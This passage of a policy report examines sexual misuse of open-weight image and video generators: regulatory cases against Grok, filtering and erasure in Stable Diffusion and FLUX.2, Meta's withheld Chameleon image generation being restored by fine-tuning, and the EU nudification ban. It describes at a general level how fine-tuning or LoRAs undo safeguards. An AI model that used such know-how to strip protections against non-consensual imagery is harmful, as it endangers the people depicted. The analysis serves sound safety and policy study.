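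On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including NCII and CSAM. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no provisional finding against the company and another update due by the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

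The European Commission was still investigating X on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules are better than enforcing the existing ones.

Public outrage changed Grok within about two weeks, while the British and European cases were still open many months later. Regulators can at least order the company that runs Grok to change the service. With an open model, they can pursue the developer, hosting sites and individual offenders, but none of these can change copies that people have already downloaded.

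### What closure costs

Hosted services are less private than local models because every prompt and photograph goes to the company. The logs that help it catch abusers also record what everyone else does. A hospital editing pictures of patients, or a designer with an unreleased product, may need a model that runs on their own machines.

Users also lose the freedom to customise. Kamachee and colleagues report that people trained 446,000 LoRAs through Civitai in 2024. Some of these were for sexual content, but most models built on Stable Diffusion 1 are for other things. A provider can sell fine-tuning, but it decides what customers may teach the model and how much they pay.

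Closed weights also limit research. Gandikota and colleagues could develop their erasure method, and others could show how quickly relearning undoes it, because Stable Diffusion's weights were public. Outsiders couldn't have done the same with DALL·E 2. Even studying a hosted service from outside can depend on the company's cooperation. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, into sexualised images on its own network, though that research was about the platform and not the weights.

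Keeping the weights closed also makes customers dependent on the provider. When X put Grok's image tools behind a subscription, people who had used them for harmless pictures lost free access too. A small company that builds its product on a hosted model risks the provider changing its prices or rules, and that provider may also be a competitor. Kamachee and colleagues strongly criticize careless open releases but still credit open models with spreading power more widely and supporting safety research. They don't try to measure these benefits, so the benefits can't be compared numerically with the number of abusive images.

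### Whether total misuse falls

If one developer keeps its weights closed, people who already use an open model for abuse can continue to do so. The decision can prevent only the additional misuse that the new model would have enabled.

Keeping weights closed may have prevented very little with still images, since the 4chan users whom Cui and colleagues studied still relied on old Stable Diffusion models more than any others. For video, though, they mainly used Wan, whose weights Alibaba published. If Alibaba had never published them, some of these users would have used another open video model, probably with worse results, and others might have kept to still images.

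Some evidence on displacement comes from the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large forum for sexual deepfakes that shut down in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish NCII. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked deepfake activity on three other sites and used trends in other kinds of pornography there to estimate the activity expected without these two events. Deepfake activity stayed at or above that estimate on all three sites.

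This suggests that many people moved, but it doesn't show that total activity stayed the same, because the three sites may have gained less activity than was lost with MrDeepfakes. Activity on one of the sites had also begun to rise before either event. The analogy with closed weights is loose because a model that was never published has no outside users to displace, unlike a forum that people already use.

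The misuse of Grok suggests that a badly run closed service can increase total misuse, even when open models are freely available. Cui and colleagues note that running SDXL at home takes a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and running Wan 2.1 takes one with 24, which many people don't have. Grok's users needed only an X account and a photograph. Many of them would presumably never have installed an image generator, although Musk's publicity makes it hard to say how much of the surge came from convenience. This supports the view that small obstacles matter to casual users. The support would be stronger if other nudification services became little or no busier after X restricted Grok, since that would suggest that most of those users stopped, but no one seems to have checked.

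### Staged release

Developers can release a model in stages instead of keeping it closed permanently or publishing it immediately. In the staged release that Kamachee and colleagues describe, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service and studies what people try to do with it. Next, it lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers. It could then publish some of the network's layers and run the rest itself, so that nobody can use the model without its cooperation. The developer publishes the full model last, if at all.

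During the fine-tuning stage, the company could see how often customers bring suppressed content back, deliberately or by accident, which the tests of FLUX.2 did not show. It could still delete the results at that point. If customers restored the content within minutes, the company could strengthen the suppression or decide not to publish the weights.

The early stages of a staged release will probably make the model look safer than it is. People who know that a company keeps logs behave more carefully than they would at home, and the most committed offenders can wait for the weights. A year of hosting with little abuse therefore doesn't show that publishing the weights would be safe, though heavy abuse would be a good reason not to publish them. Hosting a model also takes money and staff, and Kamachee and colleagues warn that staged release may be harder for academics and small developers.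 They read technical reports from ten developers of open video models, and none mentioned using staged release.

Staged release suits erasure because the company can learn what needs erasing while nobody outside has the original weights. But this takes time, during which a rival may publish an equally good model with nothing erased.

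## How developers who publish weights have chosen

Since 2022, Stability AI has published several generations of Stable Diffusion and changed its approach to sexual content more than once. Its users protested when it filtered the training data. Meta tried removing a model's entire ability to generate images, and outside researchers restored it the following month. Most other developers have disclosed too little for outsiders to tell what they did.

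### Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion version 1 in August 2022 with a removable safety filter, a licence and a user agreement. It had run a beta test first, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no report that the testers tried to make non-consensual intimate imagery. They also consider usage terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 three months later, after filtering adult images out of the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote on Discord, as The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported. Creţu and colleagues later tested removing pictures of children instead.

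Users accused Stability AI of censorship. Unstable Diffusion, a community that makes sexual images, planned to crowdfund models without restrictions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* reported that the mildest comments on Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum called the model "a step back" and "a regression." It also reported that users were angriest about losing the ability to imitate famous artists by name. Since some of the backlash was not about nudity, a developer who filtered only nudity might face less of it.

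A writer at The Algorithmic Bridge thought Stability AI had deleted artists' names from the captions. Mostaque denied targeting artists and blamed the new text encoder, whose training data included far fewer artists and celebrities than the old one's. He was in a position to know, but he also had reason to play down a change that users hated. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume the company wanted to avoid legal action. A group of artists sued the company two months later.

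Mostaque mainly answered complaints about the removal of nudity by saying that users could fine-tune it back in. He compared the model to a pizza base that people could top as they liked, and said that content is hard to remove from a trained model and much easier to add. OpenAI had reasoned the same way when it filtered the data for DALL·E 2, but it did not release that model's weights, whereas Stability AI presented the ease of adding content as a selling point.

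That answer is hard to reconcile with protecting children. Once someone teaches version 2 to draw sexual content, it can draw both sexual content and children, the combination that Mostaque said an open model mustn't have. The filter could still hinder casual users, and it meant that Stability AI hadn't deliberately supplied that combination.

The filter also removed less than the protests suggest. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, which introduced a way to steer a model away from unwanted content during image generation, compared the two versions on sexual prompts from a standard benchmark.

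| Model | Share of pictures classed as inappropriate | With steering added |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 35% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 29% | 5% |

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) based these figures on two classifiers, one of which often flagged harmless pictures, so the real difference between the versions may be larger. Gandikota and colleagues counted only exposed body parts and found that they fell by nearly half. By either measure, the model that users rejected as censored could still generate much of what the company had tried to remove. Steering did better on this test, but anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

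### Did sexual content return with SDXL?

Stability AI released SDXL in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues think the company had gone back to training on sexual images after the backlash. SDXL's technical report gives no details about such images, so they infer this from Civitai, where people used SDXL for sexual content far more than they used version 2.

That is weak evidence about the training data, since users can add sexual content themselves, as they did with Alibaba's video generator Wan, which the company said it had filtered. Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, also contradicts the inference. According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, Maier said in December 2023 that Stability AI had filtered adult content out of SDXL's data too, which had made the model worse at drawing bodies and even fingers. Maier isn't a neutral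 witness, because Civitai hosts many sexual models, and he may have been guessing about the data.

SDXL's technical report does not settle whether the model was filtered, and the disagreement affects how much the Stable Diffusion counts can show. If Kamachee and colleagues are right, sexual use fell when the company filtered and rose when it stopped, which is decent evidence that filtering matters. If Maier is right, SDXL was filtered and still became one of the most popular models for sexual content, so the low count for version 2 is probably due more to its other weaknesses.

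### Stable Diffusion 3 and the distorted bodies

The research paper for the next generation, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), gives more detail. It describes using automatic detectors to remove explicit images from the data before training. Stability AI released the weights of one version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, on 12 June 2024.

Users quickly posted many examples of its failures on Reddit, including mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies. Many blamed the removal of adult images, on the theory that a model needs naked bodies in its training data to learn anatomy. Maier blamed "safety", by which he meant Stability AI protecting itself from liability. But 404 Media's reporter didn't know whether the theory was right, and the company didn't respond to a request for comment. Techzine also treated the explanation as speculation.

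In its *License Update*, Stability AI attributed the worst problems mainly to body poses and words that appeared too rarely in the training data. This fits the theory, because a filter for sexual images could easily discard harmless pictures of people lying down or wearing little. But the company didn't say why the poses were rare. The paper describes two other filters, one for images with low aesthetic scores and one for near-duplicates, and either could have removed unusual poses. The released version was also fairly small, with 2 billion weights compared with 8 billion in the largest version.

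The best controlled evidence gives the theory little support, though it isn't a direct test. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same model with and without the 1.2% of pictures that a classifier had rated unsafe, then had each version generate 30,000 pictures from everyday captions. FID, where lower is better, was 27.9 without filtering and 28.1 with it, and a score designed to predict people's preferences hardly changed. But neither score specifically measures whether bodies are drawn correctly, so a model could draw people lying on grass badly and still do well on an average that includes street scenes and kitchens.

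Black Forest Labs says FLUX.2 is still among the most capable open models despite the filtering and suppression. That suggests filtering doesn't have to ruin a model's ability to draw anatomy, but a different filter could still have damaged Stable Diffusion 3.

The damage may instead have come from safety training after the model had learned to generate images, which would matter more for erasure. Stability AI said it had added "numerous safeguards" but didn't specify them in the announcement that 404 Media quotes. Some users reported better bodies when they told the model to avoid adult content. A model that had learned to distort images with sexual features might behave that way, but examples chosen by users can't show that this was the cause. Neither filtering nor later safety training has been proved to have distorted the bodies.

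The model's poor reception was partly due to its licence, as well as the bodies it generated. Because of the licence, Civitai temporarily banned Stable Diffusion 3 and everything built on it on 17 June. Maier feared that a future owner of the rights could demand fees for fine-tuned models or have them taken down. Stability AI then made the licence free for businesses with annual revenue of up to $1 million, and promised not to ask people to delete derived models unless they broke the law or its terms.

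By then, Civitai and two partners had announced the Open Model Initiative, which aimed to develop models with more permissive licences. Stability AI had promised a much better model within weeks, but didn't announce Stable Diffusion 3.5 until 22 October. The company admitted in its announcement, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases next-gen open-source Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024), that the June release hadn't fully met its standards.

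### Meta's Chameleon

Meta built its Chameleon models to take in text and pictures together and to produce both. On 18 June 2024, it published versions with 7 billion and 34 billion weights that produced only text, under a research-only licence (Meta, 2024). It withheld image generation, saying that risks remained despite the steps it had taken. Meta hoped that researchers would use the released models to develop better ways of detecting and preventing misuse.

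In July 2024, Chern, Su and colleagues reported in *ANOLE* that they had restored image generation to the smaller model by training fewer than 40 million of its weights, or under 0.6%, on 5,859 pictures. The training took about 30 minutes on eight A100 graphics cards. They published the restored model with their code and data, so nobody else had to repeat the work.

They judged the restored model only by looking at examples, which show convincing landscapes, food and street scenes. They gave no scores and didn't compare it with the version Meta had kept, so some image quality may have been lost. But the model could clearly generate images. Meta had trained Chameleon on pictures as well as text, and the ability had presumably stayed in the weights, as an erased concept often does.

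Chameleon differed from models with nudity erased because Meta had withheld image generation, which many people wanted for harmless reasons. That gave respectable researchers a motive to restore it, and they published the result with a warning that they had done nothing to make its images safe. Meta's caution therefore led to a public image generator without image safeguards. Releasing the full model with sexual content suppressed might have been safer, since fewer people would have had a good reason to modify it. The harm from the restored model was probably small, because people who wanted to make NCII could already use Stable Diffusion.

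### What developers of video models disclose

The three large Chinese developers, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, appear in Kamachee and colleagues' survey of ten open video models. The survey covered technical reports, licences and replies to emails.

| Measure against sexual misuse | Models | What the developers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 2 of 10 | One sentence for Wan; an email about CogVideoX |
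| Suppressing content after training, or resisting tampering | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 of 10 | At least a paragraph for Cosmos; an email about CogVideoX |
| Releasing in stages | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
| Forbidding NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 | From a single sentence to two sections |

None of the developers in Kamachee and colleagues' survey reported testing a model after harmful fine-tuning. Alibaba's licence for Wan doesn't mention non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo has one relevant line, and the model has no reported technical measure. ByteDance's licence for AnimateDiff-Lightning forbids NCII, but the survey found nothing relevant for the company's other surveyed model, SeedVR2.

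The survey covered only material in English, so there may be more in Chinese. Developers that reported no measures may also have taken some. The makers of CogVideoX had filtered their data and tested the model, but they said so only when asked and gave no details. Chinese developers weren't the only ones that left measures unreported. Stability AI announced its filter in 2022 but reported no technical measures for either of its two models in the survey.

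Black Forest Labs tested FLUX.2 against rival still-image models, including some that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had developed or funded. But testing models with prompts can't show whether a rival's developer filtered badly, filtered well but neglected something else, or took no precautions.

*Haste Makes Waste?* notes that makers of image models don't usually give details about their training data. Black Forest Labs has disclosed more than most, but it doesn't name its suppression technique, so outsiders can't look up how quickly fine-tuning undoes it in laboratory tests, as they could if the company had said it used ESD.

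### Adoption, reputation and payment

Users notice a restriction within days and complain in public. The restriction mostly benefits people who would otherwise have appeared in abusive pictures. They never learn that it protected them, so they can't thank the developer or recommend its model. Even a developer who cares about these people gets much clearer feedback from annoyed users.

Model-sharing sites add to the pressure against filtering. Civitai banned Stable Diffusion 3 over its licence, but the ban showed that a single site could cut a new model off from many of the hobbyists who might build on it. Civitai also maintains that adult training data makes models better. A developer that depends on hobbyists therefore has a commercial reason not to filter out such data, and even more reason not to announce the filtering if it does.

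A developer that earns its money from businesses may see things differently, since its customers have good reason to avoid accidental nudity.

Concern for reputation can also encourage a developer to filter, or to say little about its safeguards. Stability AI faced heavy criticism for what version 1 had learned from and what people made with it, which gave the company a reason to be seen filtering. But describing safeguards also gives critics something to examine. Kamachee and colleagues argue that secrecy therefore reinforces itself, because developers who volunteer details attract more criticism than those who say nothing. Stability AI's history fits this argument. Users attacked the filter it had announced for version 2, and the technical report for SDXL didn't discuss filtering, though the company might have had other reasons for leaving it out.

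Payment companies can act faster than regulators. Their pressure contributed to Civitai's ban on models of real people, and one card processor cut the site off. But this pressure falls on hosting sites and on apps that charge for images. A developer that gives its weights away has no card payments to lose, so the pressure gives it little direct reason to erase concepts.

### What the EU ban asks of people who publish weights

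The law could change these incentives. The EU's ban on nudification began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act and postpones some of its other duties, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

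A new clause in the AI Act, quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, prohibits supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A second clause covers CSAM. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, though the wording goes beyond apps. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

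Accounts of the law describe the first clause as narrower than its literal wording, which could cover almost any good image generator because somebody can probably get it to produce a nude picture of a real person. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the deal negotiators reached in May covers systems sold for making such pictures and systems supplied "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent them. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, refers to "adequate technical safeguards", such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. On this reading, a general-purpose image model is lawful if its safeguards are good enough.

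It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who publishes only weights. It applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A developer who uploads only a checkpoint might argue that the duty falls on whoever builds an app around it. That argument would be weaker if the developer also supplied software for generating images from prompts. An open-source licence wouldn't help, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices.

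If the ban does apply, the safeguards that Kitson mentions are of little use in an open-weight release, because the developer can't detect abuse on other people's computers and users can remove any checks on their prompts. The developer can still change what the weights can do, by filtering the training data or by suppressing content after training. The ban could therefore push developers of open models towards erasure, even though the examples seem to be meant for hosted services.

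Erasing nudity would match the clause fairly well, since both concern intimate parts and sexual activity. It would also remove lawful uses, because the law allows such pictures if the person shown has given explicit consent. A hosted service could try to verify that consent, but a checkpoint can't. Both the clause and the erasure would probably miss many of the pictures of women in bikinis that Grok produced.

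Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament were worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

### Could removable erasure count as a reasonable safeguard?

Arkansas Act 827, which lets the state sue an image generator's developer over deepfakes, raises the same problem. It calls for "reasonable safeguards", but the passages that Kamachee and colleagues quote don't list acceptable ones or specify how long a safeguard must withstand an attempt to remove it.

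A developer of an erased model could argue that the offender had used an altered version rather than the developer's own technology. That might persuade a court if the offender had spent days retraining the model, but it would be less persuasive if the offender had downloaded a popular LoRA, because the developer could easily have foreseen that.

The developer's better argument is that a legal requirement for "reasonable" measures can't mean permanent ones. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard in an open model. If the law required a permanent safeguard, hardly any capable image model could be published lawfully in Arkansas or the EU. Legislators could have banned such releases outright but asked for reasonable measures instead, so they seem to have accepted that some will fail.

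But not every removable measure should count. The filter in the first Stable Diffusion took seconds to switch off, so it would be a poor defence for someone who publishes weights. Plain ESD is better, since a user has to train the model or find a file to undo it, but researchers have repeatedly shown that a few minutes of training can be enough. A developer would struggle to justify relying on ESD alone and testing it only with prompts.

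A court or regulator would probably also ask what else the developer could reasonably have done. ResAlign, for example, takes little compute, and its erasure survives fine-tuning on harmless data better than ESD's. A developer who had filtered the training data, used a method like this and measured how long it survived fine-tuning would have a much stronger case, even if somebody eventually defeated the method. The test results would matter as much as the technique, because they would show that the developer had taken the main threat seriously.

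Without such a standard, the laws could encourage erasure that may not withstand fine-tuning. A company might spend an hour applying whichever method looks best in a prompt test and keep the result as a legal defense. Regulators could discourage this by asking for fine-tuning test results before they accept erasure as a safeguard.

### The main releases compared

The table covers measures against sexual content only.

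| Developer | Model | Date | Measure | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | Removable filter on finished pictures | The filter's code, but not the concepts it blocked |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | November 2022 | Adult images filtered from the data | The filter it used and the reason |
| Stability AI | SDXL | July 2023 | Disputed | No details in the technical report |
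| ByteDance | AnimateDiff-Lightning | March 2024 | No technical measure reported | Licence terms against NCII |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | June 2024 | Explicit images filtered from the data | A short passage in the research paper |
| Meta | Chameleon | June 2024 | Image generation withheld | The decision and a brief reason |
| Tencent | HunyuanVideo | December 2024 | No technical measure reported | One line in the licence |
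| Alibaba | Wan 2.1 | 2025 | Sexual content filtered from the data | One sentence |
| ByteDance | SeedVR2 | 2025 | None reported | Nothing relevant |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | Data filtering and suppression after training | Relative test results, but not the suppression technique |
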